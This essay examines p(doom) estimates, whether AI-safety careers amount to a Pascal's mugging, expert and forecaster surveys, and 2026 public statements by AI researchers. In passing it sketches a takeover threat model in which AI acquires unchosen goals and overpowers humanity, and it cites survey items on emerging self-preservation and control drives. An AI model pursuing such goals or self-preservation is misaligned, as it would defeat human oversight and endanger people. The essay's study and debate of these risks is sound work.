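Here the advocate replaced the forecast with a claim about the size of the future, then treated the official's remark about accidents as an admission about extinction. The advocate defended the same ban throughout but gave a different reason for it at each step, and went back to "probably" without repairing the gap. The official might have stopped this early by asking the advocate to write down one event, one date and one probability, and then to say what the government should do if the probability were a hundred times lower.

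## The size of the risk and the difference one can make

The official and the advocate were arguing about how likely AI is to kill everyone. Someone deciding whether to spend a career or a donation on the problem also needs to know how likely their own effort is to change the outcome. The philosopher Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that both sides are wrong in the dispute over whether AI safety is a Pascal's mugging. People who say it can't be a mugging because p(doom) is high confuse the probability of doom with the probability that one person can make a difference. People who call it a mugging underestimate the second probability.

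### God's coin

In Thornley's story, everyone knows that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley says he will make the coin land heads if you give him your wallet. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at 1 in a bajillion, but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. When you say this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be one, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50 per cent.

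Paying the stranger changes the outcome only if he has the power and the coin would otherwise have landed tails. The chance of both is 1 in 2 bajillion, and multiplying it by 10 bajillion people gives an expected five people saved from hell in exchange for your wallet. Someone who accepts fanaticism should pay. Thornley expects you to refuse, and the 50 per cent chance doesn't change your mind, because you doubted the stranger's power.

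One reader found the story so strange that they might as well hand over the wallet, since God could be testing them. But the example works just as well with an asteroid that has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth and a stranger who offers to deflect it for cash.

So a high p(doom) can't show on its own that work on AI safety isn't a Pascal's mugging. The safety workers' estimates in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* are a good answer to someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, but not to someone who doubts that any work would help. Another reader called Thornley's argument a straw man, because everyone they knew who disliked donating to AI safety already thought the chance of having a good influence was too low. Thornley replied that this chance was exactly the right thing to focus on.

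Thornley still thinks your chance of averting doom is high enough, because the situation is unsettled and you are at most about four degrees of separation from the presidents and company heads who matter most. You can influence them through the people in between.

This reason is weaker than it sounds. If each of four people in a chain has a 1 in 10 chance of persuading the next, your message gets through 1 time in 10,000. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, it gets through 1 time in 100 million, and the person at the top still has to do something that decides the outcome. Thornley is right that your chances are far better than 1 in a bajillion, and we know that people sometimes persuade officials, while we have no comparable evidence of the stranger's powers. But four degrees of separation also connect you to the people who decide about malaria and nuclear weapons, so the connection isn't a reason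 to work on AI risk in particular.

### Three factors

You can estimate the chance that you make a difference by multiplying three numbers:

difference made = baseline risk × fraction of the risk that a programme removes × your share of the programme

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and 10,000 people spend their careers on a programme that removes 1% of that risk. If you do an equal share of the work, you lower the chance of extinction by 10% × 1% × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is about 820 lives saved in expectation.

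The next table keeps the programme and your share the same and changes only the baseline risk.

| Baseline risk | Difference you make | Expected present-day lives |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5 per cent (Yudkowsky's figure) | about 1 in a million | 8,200 |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 10 million | 820 |
| 0.38 per cent (the superforecasters' median) | about 1 in 260 million | 31 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion | 0.008 |

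The good your career does depends heavily on the baseline risk. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* puts the cost of saving a life through the best global health charities at roughly $5,000. At that price, your career does as much good as donating $4.1 million to those charities if the baseline risk is 10 per cent, and as much as donating $41 if it is 1 in a million.

Gowers's calculation about mathematicians, which came to over eight million expected lives, leaves out the third factor. He was writing about the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman set up in September 2026. The figure corresponds to cutting a 10 per cent risk by a hundredth, or 0.1 percentage points, and it is the total for all the mathematicians. If 1,000 of them shared the work equally, each would save an expected 8,200 lives, and if 10,000 did, each would save 820.

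Gowers says the work is surely worth doing if mathematicians can achieve such a reduction, but this conclusion depends mostly on whether they can. Tsimerman himself thinks an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more, especially in the short term. But one mathematician may contribute much less to a treaty than to a theorem, so they could still do more good by working on the theorem.

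The microdooms post tries to estimate one person's effect directly. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so averting one saves about 8,000 present-day lives in expectation. The post calls its models extremely naive, and they assume a baseline risk above 20 per cent.

| Model | What it assumes | Microdooms averted by one career |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | A field of 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, but each newcomer adds less than the last | 49 |
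| Straight line | Growing from 350 people to 10,000 cuts the risk by 10 points | 10 |
| Unequal talent | The present 350 people cut the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90 per cent of the good | 31 for the median person, 286 on average |

These figures are 100 to nearly 3,000 times the 0.1 microdooms in the first example. Part of the gap comes from the number of people sharing the credit, but most comes from assuming that safety work can remove 10 or 20 percentage points of risk, where the first example assumed a tenth of a point. The diminishing-returns curve also implies that the first 350 people account for about half of the possible benefit. The post gives no evidence that so few people have cut the risk by 10 points, which would be an extraordinary achievement. On the same curve, someone who joins a field of 10,000 averts fewer than two microdooms.

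As the last row shows, a few people do nearly all the work, so the median person's share is about a ninth of what it would be if everyone contributed equally. A commenter added that research counts for less if someone else would soon have done it anyway.

These sums count only people alive now. Once you count future generations, a high baseline risk may no longer strengthen the case for action. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts with a simple model in which the risk of extinction is the same in every century and each century humanity survives is equally valuable.

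If that risk is 20 per cent, getting through this century is worth five centuries of human life, this one and an expected four more. Removing a tenth of this century's risk adds two percentage points to the chance of getting through, and 2 per cent of five centuries is a tenth of a century. If the risk is only 2 per cent, removing a tenth of it adds 0.2 points, but getting through is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. The value of removing a tenth of the risk therefore doesn't depend on the baseline. Removing one percentage point, however, is worth ten times more when the baseline is 2 per cent than when it is 20.

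Advocates can't use a high p(doom) to strengthen an argument from the size of the future unless they accept the time of perils hypothesis.

### Small shares of a large effort

Chances like 1 in 10 million remind many people of Pascal's wager. A reader of *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, who went on to give MIRI $100, asked Yudkowsky whether adding a tiny chance of a very large good was a bad reason to give. Yudkowsky answered that this is not Pascal's wager, because each small unit of work on a large effort that either succeeds or fails will "unavoidably" add only a small chance of success.

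To see why, suppose a problem will be solved once enough people work on it, and the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10,000. Each person who joins has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the one who brings the total to the number needed. Yet if all 10,000 join, they are certain to solve the problem.

With the stranger's offer, the chances don't add up in the same way. If 10,000 people give him their wallets, the chance that he can turn the coin is still 1 in a bajillion, because he is lying either to all of them or to none. This is why Yudkowsky applies his cut-offs to whole projects and not to single donations. A donor who splits $10,000 into a hundred gifts makes each one a hundred times less likely to matter, and it would be odd if splitting the money turned a sensible donation into a Pascal's mugging.

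Thornley's test, which looks at your own chance of making a difference, can give the wrong answer here if you apply it to each gift separately. It works well for spotting the stranger, whose whole plan is improbable. For a small donor, it is better to ask first whether the programme has a reasonable chance of success, and then whether the donation buys a fair share of that chance.

Voting works similarly. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* describes a common view of voting as a kind of charity. If you have a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better party would be worth $1,000 to each of 10 million citizens, your vote is worth a hundredth of a cent to you and $1,000 to the country. A commenter noted that the size of the electorate doesn't change the vote's value to the country, as long as the chance shrinks in proportion. With 100 million voters and citizens,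 your vote is ten times less likely to be decisive but would help ten times as many people. The same reasoning applies to signing a petition or joining a protest.

The comparison isn't perfect. A vote for the losing side still changes the margin, which may influence what the winners do, whereas extinction doesn't come in degrees. Voting may also help keep democracy going whatever the result. We know how votes add up to a result, but nobody knows whether 10,000 AI safety researchers would be enough, or ten million. If no realistic number would be enough, the researchers are more like the people handing over their wallets.

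### A career on a 1 in 20,000 chance

Some people accept this arithmetic and still call the work Pascalian. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that a person working on AI safety lowers existential risk by about 50 in a million or less, close to the microdooms post's 49. The commenter wouldn't devote their life to a religion if the chance that it was true and that their actions mattered were that low, even with infinite bliss at stake, and for the same reason wouldn't devote a career to AI safety.

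Someone replied that 50 in a million is 1 in 20,000, and that people wouldn't call entering a lottery with those odds Pascalian if the prize more than covered the ticket price. They added that people also vote, fight in wars and campaign for policies that might prevent nuclear war. The commenter answered that it depends on how much you have to give up. Voting takes little time, but spending a whole career on nuclear policy seems Pascalian, and so does fighting in a war if your only aim is to decide who wins, though many people fight for other reasons, such as doing their part.

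The same pattern applies to seatbelts. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* puts the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey at around 1 in 100 million, and says wearing a seatbelt is still a good idea. But buckling up takes a couple of seconds, and someone can reasonably want to be fairly sure that their life's work did some good, as the commenter did about their own career.

Still, that wish concerns one's own life and makes no difference to the people at risk. One career that cuts the risk by 50 in a million saves an expected 410,000 of them. On the diminishing-returns curve, a thousand more careers would cut the risk by over two percentage points, saving about 190 million lives in expectation. If all thousand people refuse because their own chance of making a difference is too small, none of that reduction happens.

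A reader of Thornley's post made this point with a version of the alley in which you can take a huge number of small actions that together are certain to send everyone to heaven. If you turned down each one as a mugging, everyone would go to hell. The commenter could truthfully reply that they control only their own career, but the calculation for one career already accounts for that.

### The chance of making things worse

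The formula assumes that a programme lowers the risk. In Thornley's story, paying the stranger either makes heads more likely or does nothing. A reader objected that AI safety is different because small chances of averting doom come with small chances of causing it. The reader thought that most people in the field consider some respected kinds of safety work harmful and disagree only about which ones. Thornley agreed that anyone going into AI safety should count both chances.

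*Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* quotes a speaker who worries that well-meant warnings about AI may have helped create DeepMind and OpenAI and sped up AI progress. The speaker didn't claim that this was true or clearly bad, but had not seen effective altruists give it much attention. The post also quotes the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, who in 2020 advised very good machine-learning engineers to consider working for OpenAI or DeepMind. An engineer who followed that advice may have made AI safer or only sped up its arrival.

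You can account for possible harm by adding a fourth factor to the formula, the chance that the work helps minus the chance that it does equal harm. If you think those chances are 55 and 45 per cent, the difference is 10 points, and the 820 lives in the first example fall to 82. If the chances are actually reversed, the expected result is 82 deaths. A low baseline risk can make safety work nearly worthless, but not harmful. If the work does more harm than good, a high baseline makes the expected harm larger, because there is more risk for the work to increase.

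### When doom is nearly certain

In the table of baseline risks, Yudkowsky's 99.5 per cent gives the most expected lives saved, but only because the programme is assumed to remove a hundredth of the risk in every row. People who are nearly certain of doom usually think the problem is extremely hard or that there is very little time. If they are right, the programme would probably remove much less than a hundredth.

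Yudkowsky made this point in his April Fool's Day post about dying with dignity. According to a comment that he and Soares endorsed, only the post's title and last answer were jokes.

In the post he pictures the chance of survival as an S-shaped curve, flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. He thinks humanity is so far along the flat bottom that doubling its chance of survival would only move that chance "from 0% to 0%". He therefore measures dignity by "humanity's log odds of survival". The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Each doubling of the odds adds one to their base-two logarithm, which he counts as one bit of dignity.

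The value of a bit depends heavily on where you start.

| p(doom) at the start | Chance of survival before and after one bit | Expected present-day lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9 per cent | 0.1 → 0.2 per cent | 8.2 million |
| 99 per cent | 1 → 2 per cent | 80 million |
| 90 per cent | 10 → 18 per cent | 670 million |
| 50 per cent | 50 → 67 per cent | 1.4 billion |
| 10 per cent | 90 → 95 per cent | 390 million |
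| 1 per cent | 99 → 99.5 per cent | 41 million |

One bit lowers the chance of extinction about 170 times as much when that chance is 50 per cent as when it is 99.9 per cent. If 10,000 people together gained the bit in the first row, each would have lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million, the same as in the example with a 10 per cent baseline.

One reader of the post wrote that people had been right to reject the comparison to Pascal's mugging when the question was how likely doom was, but that it was "entirely appropriate" if the chance of preventing doom was as small as Yudkowsky suggested. The reader thought the problem began when the chance of success was around 1 in 1,000, and would withdraw the objection if that chance was above 1 per cent. Someone answered that 1 in 100 was obviously far too good a chance for humanity to give up on, but agreed that working hard would be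 pointless if the chance were small enough. In another discussion, a questioner asked someone who seemed to think the outcome was overdetermined by a factor of 2⁷⁵ why they worked on AI safety instead of earning money to buy mosquito nets.

Measuring log odds may keep people motivated, but it can also change which work they choose. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that humanity's chance of survival is 0.1 per cent, and think there is a 10 per cent chance that it is really 50 per cent. A project that adds one bit in either case raises the chance of survival by about 1.8 percentage points on average, and 95 per cent of that gain comes from the hopeful case. If you care about expected lives, you should choose projects that would work well in that case. If you care about bits, you should mostly choose projects for the gloomy case, because a bit is worth the same in both and you think the gloomy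 case is much more likely.

Yudkowsky argues against betting on the hopeful case because people who do this rarely stop at one comfortable assumption. They assume away each new unpleasant fact, and soon they are planning for a world far from the real one. That is a good warning about a common habit, but it doesn't show that a single, carefully stated bet is a mistake. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objects to his "death with dignity" framing for another reason. Its author finds the phrase depressing and doesn't expect it to help them raise the log odds of survival. The post instead suggests playing to your outs, which in card games are the cards that would still let you win.

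### One person's choice and a government's

A government decides how large the whole programme will be, so its share is close to 1. If it removes a hundredth of a 10 per cent risk, it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000 and saves an expected 8.2 million lives, the same result as Gowers's. It can't control what companies in other countries build, so it may remove less of the risk than it hopes. An official inside the government has only an individual's share, though usually a much larger one than a donor's.

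This difference explains part of the disagreement about Thornley's argument. A reader on LessWrong told him that people who answer the mugging charge by citing a high p(doom) are usually talking about what society or the United States should do, and assume that strong action would work. Thornley had mostly heard that answer given to individuals who feared that Pascalian reasoning had drawn them into AI safety. He agreed that nobody needs to spell out that the world or the US government could avert doom, but thought the claim that one person could do so was "way too doubtful to leave implicit".

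*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of a 10 per cent existential risk from AI over the next century, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is the same every decade. Shulman and Thornley count only disasters that kill at least five billion of the world's roughly nine billion people, so an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

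That is a large risk for one person to face, and almost nobody can do much about it alone. Airline passengers are in a similar position, since they want safe engines but can't inspect them. Giving up your career to lower your own risk of death by 1 in 10 million would not be worthwhile, but paying a modest tax to lower it by 1 in 1,000 could be.

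## What evidence each framing needs, and how good the numbers are

Shulman and Thornley's 1 per cent chance of dying in a catastrophe depends partly on Ord's estimate for AI, which is one philosopher's judgement. We can't calculate the risk from past frequencies, because we have no record of other civilisations building advanced AI. A rough number can be good enough to support one claim about AI risk and useless for another.

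### What each claim has to prove

The tiny-odds argument needs evidence that the proposed work is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. It needs almost no evidence that a catastrophe is possible, since nobody can show that the probability is exactly zero. For someone reasoning by expected value, the work only has to be slightly more likely to help than to harm, but there still has to be a reason to believe that it is. If the research may also speed AI up, finding that reason takes evidence about the research's effects.

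The moderate-risk claim needs reasons that hold up when experts disagree. If one expert puts the risk at 20 per cent, another puts it at 0.1 per cent, and you think the first has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, your average is 2.1 per cent. To get it below 1 per cent, you would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that the worried expert is wrong, so the moderate claim is fairly hard to reject. But the advocate has to explain why the worried expert deserves that 1 in 10 chance. If a high estimate were enough, any alarming theory would qualify, including the one in Thorstad's carols example.

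The likely-doom claim needs an argument strong enough to rule out most other outcomes. Suppose catastrophe requires five steps: people build AI more capable than themselves, they do it before anyone knows how to control it, the AI acquires goals that nobody chose, it can overpower humanity, and no other AI stops it. If every step is equally likely once the earlier ones have happened, the second column shows the minimum probability each step must have.

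| Overall probability | Probability needed at each of five steps |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 87 per cent |
| 99.5 per cent | 99.9 per cent |

A sceptical commenter assigned five similar steps probabilities of 95, 65, 20, 50 and 15 per cent, which multiply to just under 1 per cent. Someone replied that many companies are building many AI systems, so one may cause a disaster even if each is unlikely to. Ten independent systems, each with the commenter's estimated risk, would bring the total to about 9 per cent. The systems would hardly be independent, since companies train them in similar ways, but a person who counts many systems can reach a high total without being nearly certain of every step.

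Someone moving from Brennan's 1 per cent to Yudkowsky's 99.5 per cent would need evidence about 20,000 times as likely to appear if doom is coming as if it isn't. Moving from 1 per cent to 50 per cent would take evidence 99 times as likely.

### What AI researchers say

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. People usually quote the 2023 figures because the survey's leader was still describing the 2024 results as coming soon in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025. In 2023, 2,778 researchers took part, and 1,321 of them answered a question about how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no date given. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent,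 which is much higher because some researchers gave very large numbers. Like many p(doom) figures, these combine extinction with disempowerment, so they don't show how many people the researchers expect to die.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited. He explains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the doomers' perspective for granted. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the median is too high. But even if everyone who didn't take part would have answered zero, which surely overstates the bias, roughly one in 14 invited researchers would have put the risk at 5 per cent or more. That is a small minority, but a sceptic would need to explain why so many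 specialists are wrong.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked people to rate their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale instead of asking for probabilities. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Two-thirds were academics, and about 9 per cent worked on AI safety.

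| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77 per cent |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51 per cent |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43 per cent |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42 per cent |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35 per cent |

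Since 77 per cent of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43 per cent agreed that people overstate the risks, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent could hold both views if they think other people put it at 90. So we can't tell from the 77 per cent figure whether respondents accept the moderate-risk claim or think the risk is much smaller.

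Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety tended to be less worried. Only 21 per cent said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It means the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not having read the arguments. That may be true, but the correlation between knowing this term and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which explains only about 5 per cent of the variation. The cause could also run the other way, since people who find the risk plausible may be more likely to read about it. Field also gave respondents one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology, and their views barely changed.

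Other surveys ask about researchers' worries and policy preferences. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Responsible AI UK) reports that a University College London team asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and existential risk was not the main answer. A researcher could put extinction at 5 per cent and still name misinformation, which is already happening. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could want that because they think doom is likely, or because they think even a 2 per cent risk is far too high.

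### What forecasters say

The superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and reported on in 2023. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Specialists in existential risk had the highest median of any group, 4.75 per cent for extinction from AI by 2100 (Shendruk 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). In nearly every group, individual answers ran from zero to about 75 per cent.

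*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents the Forecasting Research Institute's newest results, from a survey run between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The answers depended on how fast AI improves by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert gave 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, and the figures were 1, 5 and 10 per cent. Someone who thought these two scenarios equally likely, and no others possible, would arrive at 6 per cent by 2100.

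This event is much less severe than extinction. A catastrophe that killed a billion people would count, even if the other seven billion recovered. But a world in which AI takes control and kills hardly anyone would not count, though many people would include it in their p(doom).

In 2023 the institute brought together 22 experts and forecasters with opposite views to find out why they disagreed. The worried group gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent even after long discussions. One participant later said that many of the sceptics expected AI to be enormously important but doubted that it would kill everyone. The study's definition of catastrophe covered extinction and a collapse in which the population stays below a million for at least a million years, but not the permanent disempowerment of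 a larger population. The same participant put his own p(doom) at 20 to 30 per cent and extinction below 5 per cent, so much of the disagreement between people like him and the sceptics may come from which outcomes they count.

| Who answered | What they were estimating | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12 per cent |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38 per cent |
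| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2 per cent |
| Existential-risk specialists, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 4.75 per cent |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5 per cent |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 10 per cent |
| Worried group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20 per cent |
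| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40 to 60 per cent |

The Harvard figure is the median answer before the event began. *Views on AI Existential Risk* gives several likely reasons why it differs from the AI researchers' figure, including who chose to attend, a change in the question's wording and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. Selection probably affects the figures throughout the table. The institute picked the two 2023 groups because they disagreed, and people who become specialists in existential risk usually think the risk is real.

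Wording can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5 per cent. When it asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The first answer fits the moderate-risk claim and the second is below Lewis's threshold of one in a million, so the answer format can decide which framing people appear to support if they haven't thought much about the question. Experts may be less affected by wording, but a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the reading material for one of the institute's studies listed seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5 per cent, and suspected that the experts had stayed close to them.

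### Who has been right so far?

On the 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025, the superforecasters and the experts did about equally well overall, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, however, the superforecasters especially, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored significantly higher than the forecasters expected on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The superforecasters also gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

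Some forecasters did better. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the median of one set of forecasts was mostly right on benchmarks of AI research ability. Three-quarters of those forecasters also gave more than a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

Forecasters' records on AI progress give some reason to doubt the superforecasters' low p(doom) figures, but they don't show that the people who were right about progress are also right about doom. Forecasters who expected slow progress probably gave too little chance to dangerous AI arriving by 2100, and correcting this raises their p(doom) only up to a limit. If a forecaster gave advanced AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving and doom a 2 per cent chance if it did, their p(doom) was 0.4 per cent. Making its arrival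 certain raises that to 2 per cent. To go further, you need evidence that they were also wrong about what such an AI would do, and benchmark scores provide little of that.

The institute partly removed this problem in its 2026 survey by telling the experts to assume rapid progress. Their median estimate of the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity was still 10 per cent. This is good evidence for the moderate-risk claim but doesn't support the claim that doom is likely.

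### How one estimate went from 3 to 17 per cent

In 2025 an author on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to work out a p(doom) carefully, starting from the podcast host Liron Shapira's list of eleven reasons why AI might not kill us. The reasons included "AGI isn't coming soon" and "unaligned ASI will spare us" (ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability). The author gave each reason a probability, admitting that one of the probabilities rested on "nothing but vibes", and combined them to get a p(doom) of 37.5 per cent.

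The author thought 37.5 per cent was far too high, so they multiplied it by three factors: 0.75 because people have often wrongly predicted the end of the world, 0.2 because superforecasters were relaxed about AI, and 0.6 because AI developers and governments were acting as though things would be fine. Together these come to 0.09, which reduces the estimate to 3.38 per cent.

The author called the multipliers Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, not the probability. A probability of 37.5 per cent is odds of 0.6 to 1. Multiplying by 0.09 gives 0.054 to 1, or a probability of 5.1 per cent. The three factors also overlap, since superforecasters surely knew that earlier predictions of doom had been wrong and that AI companies were continuing their work. Using only the superforecasters' factor gives 10.7 per cent.

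A year later the author published a new figure, 17.42 per cent. The basic model had risen only to 42.22, mainly because of new evidence about AI systems misbehaving and faster progress. The author had now dropped two of the three multipliers, deciding that it had been naive to take comfort from the silence of officials, and that nobody could have survived to remark on an earlier human extinction. In place of the third came a weighted average, with 60 per cent of the weight on the superforecasters' latest median of 0.88 per cent:

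0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 42.22 = 17.42

If the author had used this method in 2025, the estimate would have been about 15.5 per cent. So roughly 12 points of the 14-point rise came from a change in the arithmetic, and 2 came from a year of events. The author says much the same, which makes this a poor example for critics who think advocates' estimates rose because higher ones were convenient.

| Method | Result |
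|---|---|
| The basic model, 2025 | 37.5 per cent |
| Three multipliers on the probability | 3.38 per cent |
| The same multipliers on the odds | 5.1 per cent |
| Only the superforecasters' multiplier, on the odds | 10.7 per cent |
| The basic model, 2026 | 42.2 per cent |
| Averaged with the superforecasters at 60 per cent weight | 17.4 per cent |
| The same, at the 80 per cent weight the author preferred in 2025 | 9.1 per cent |
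| At 60 per cent weight, but averaging the logarithms of the odds | 4.9 per cent |

Statisticians use both of the averaging methods in the last three rows, and the choice between them changes the answer by a factor of more than three. The author acknowledged that either choice would have been largely arbitrary. The average also mixes two different events, because the superforecasters estimated the chance that a tenth of humanity dies, a smaller disaster than what the author means by doom.

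Every method in the table puts this person's p(doom) between 1 and 50 per cent. With these inputs, the moderate-risk claim therefore holds under all the arbitrary choices, and the difference between 3 and 17 per cent doesn't matter. A reader who rejects the inputs can still get a much lower answer. The commenter with the five steps reached about 1 per cent by multiplication, then cut it to near 1 in 10,000 because the idea resembled a doomsday cult and because detailed predictions about the far future usually fail.

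### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reported his view that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes". In another post Coxon wrote that people who build AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

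Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and gave his own estimate, ">10% within the next decade". He wrote that nobody at the company yet had a plan for aligning superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter noted that he considered current models low-risk. This is consistent with his estimate, because he was worried about systems that don't exist yet.

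Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts from other employees who joined in. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction but found the pace terrifying. Drake Thomas of Anthropic said he would burn his shares in the company for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. The same week, AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction.

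Within a fortnight, others were repeating Hubinger's estimate with an earlier date. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), gave no date. On 16 September Shendruk, who was criticising the estimate, restated it as a chance of more than 10 per cent that AI will destroy us by 2030. Five days later The Irish Times published *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), a column on whether to invest in a pension. A line below the headline put the odds of humans still existing in 2030 at almost 90 per cent.

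The most likely explanation is that people replaced Hubinger's "next decade" with Coxon's "end of the decade", which makes a large difference. If the risk were spread evenly over ten years, a 10 per cent chance by September 2036 would mean between 3 and 5 per cent by 2030. Someone who thinks today's models are low-risk would put most of the danger later. Hubinger did write that Coxon was correct, but this is weak evidence that he endorsed the earlier date. Coxon had said only that AI *could* kill everyone by then, and people can agree with that at almost any probability.

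Shendruk's main objection is that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign". She contrasts it with the chance of rain, for which forecasters have physics and centuries of records, and with the chance of dying in a plane crash. She argues that averaging baseless numbers only gives another baseless number, and that an expert's p(doom) rests on reputation rather than a method. She also thinks p(doom) distracts from current harms, such as scammers using deepfakes of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman.

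She is right that Hubinger measured nothing, and the Forum author's table shows how little the decimal places mean. Her other arguments are weaker. She writes that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and been wrong every time, but only people whose world had survived could check that record, so they would find the same thing however dangerous the world was. Extinction talk may benefit AI companies, which is a reason to doubt their motives. But Coxon gave up his job at one and Thomas said he would give up his shares, so neither looks like a marketer, though they may be sincere and mistaken.

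### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Shendruk relies on the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have made the fullest case that such probabilities shouldn't guide policy. A forecaster could justify a probability by counting past cases, deriving it from a theory, or using personal judgement. Astronomers can use the first two methods for asteroids by counting craters and calculating orbits. AI has never caused an extinction, and nobody has a theory from which to calculate the probability, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters have no knowledge or model that makes their judgement better than anyone else's.

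Skill at ordinary forecasting doesn't fill the gap, because nobody can test whether it carries over to events this rare. Suppose one forecaster gives AI catastrophe a 10 per cent chance by 2100 and another gives 0.1 per cent. If no catastrophe happens by then, the first will have given that outcome a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.999, which favours the second by only 1.11 to 1. It would take about 44 such disagreements, over separate dangers that all passed harmlessly, for the record to favour the second by 100 to 1.

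The likely-doom claim does better on this test because, as the boldest claim, it is the easiest for experience to refute. If somebody builds superhuman AI with today's methods and people are still alive long afterwards, that would count about 200 to 1 against someone who had put the chance of doom at 99.5 per cent. But getting that evidence means running the risk.

Several readers of the essay agreed that the numbers were poor but disputed what it concluded from this. One pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, and asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. The question is fair, and it applies equally to advocates who are confident that restrictions would help.

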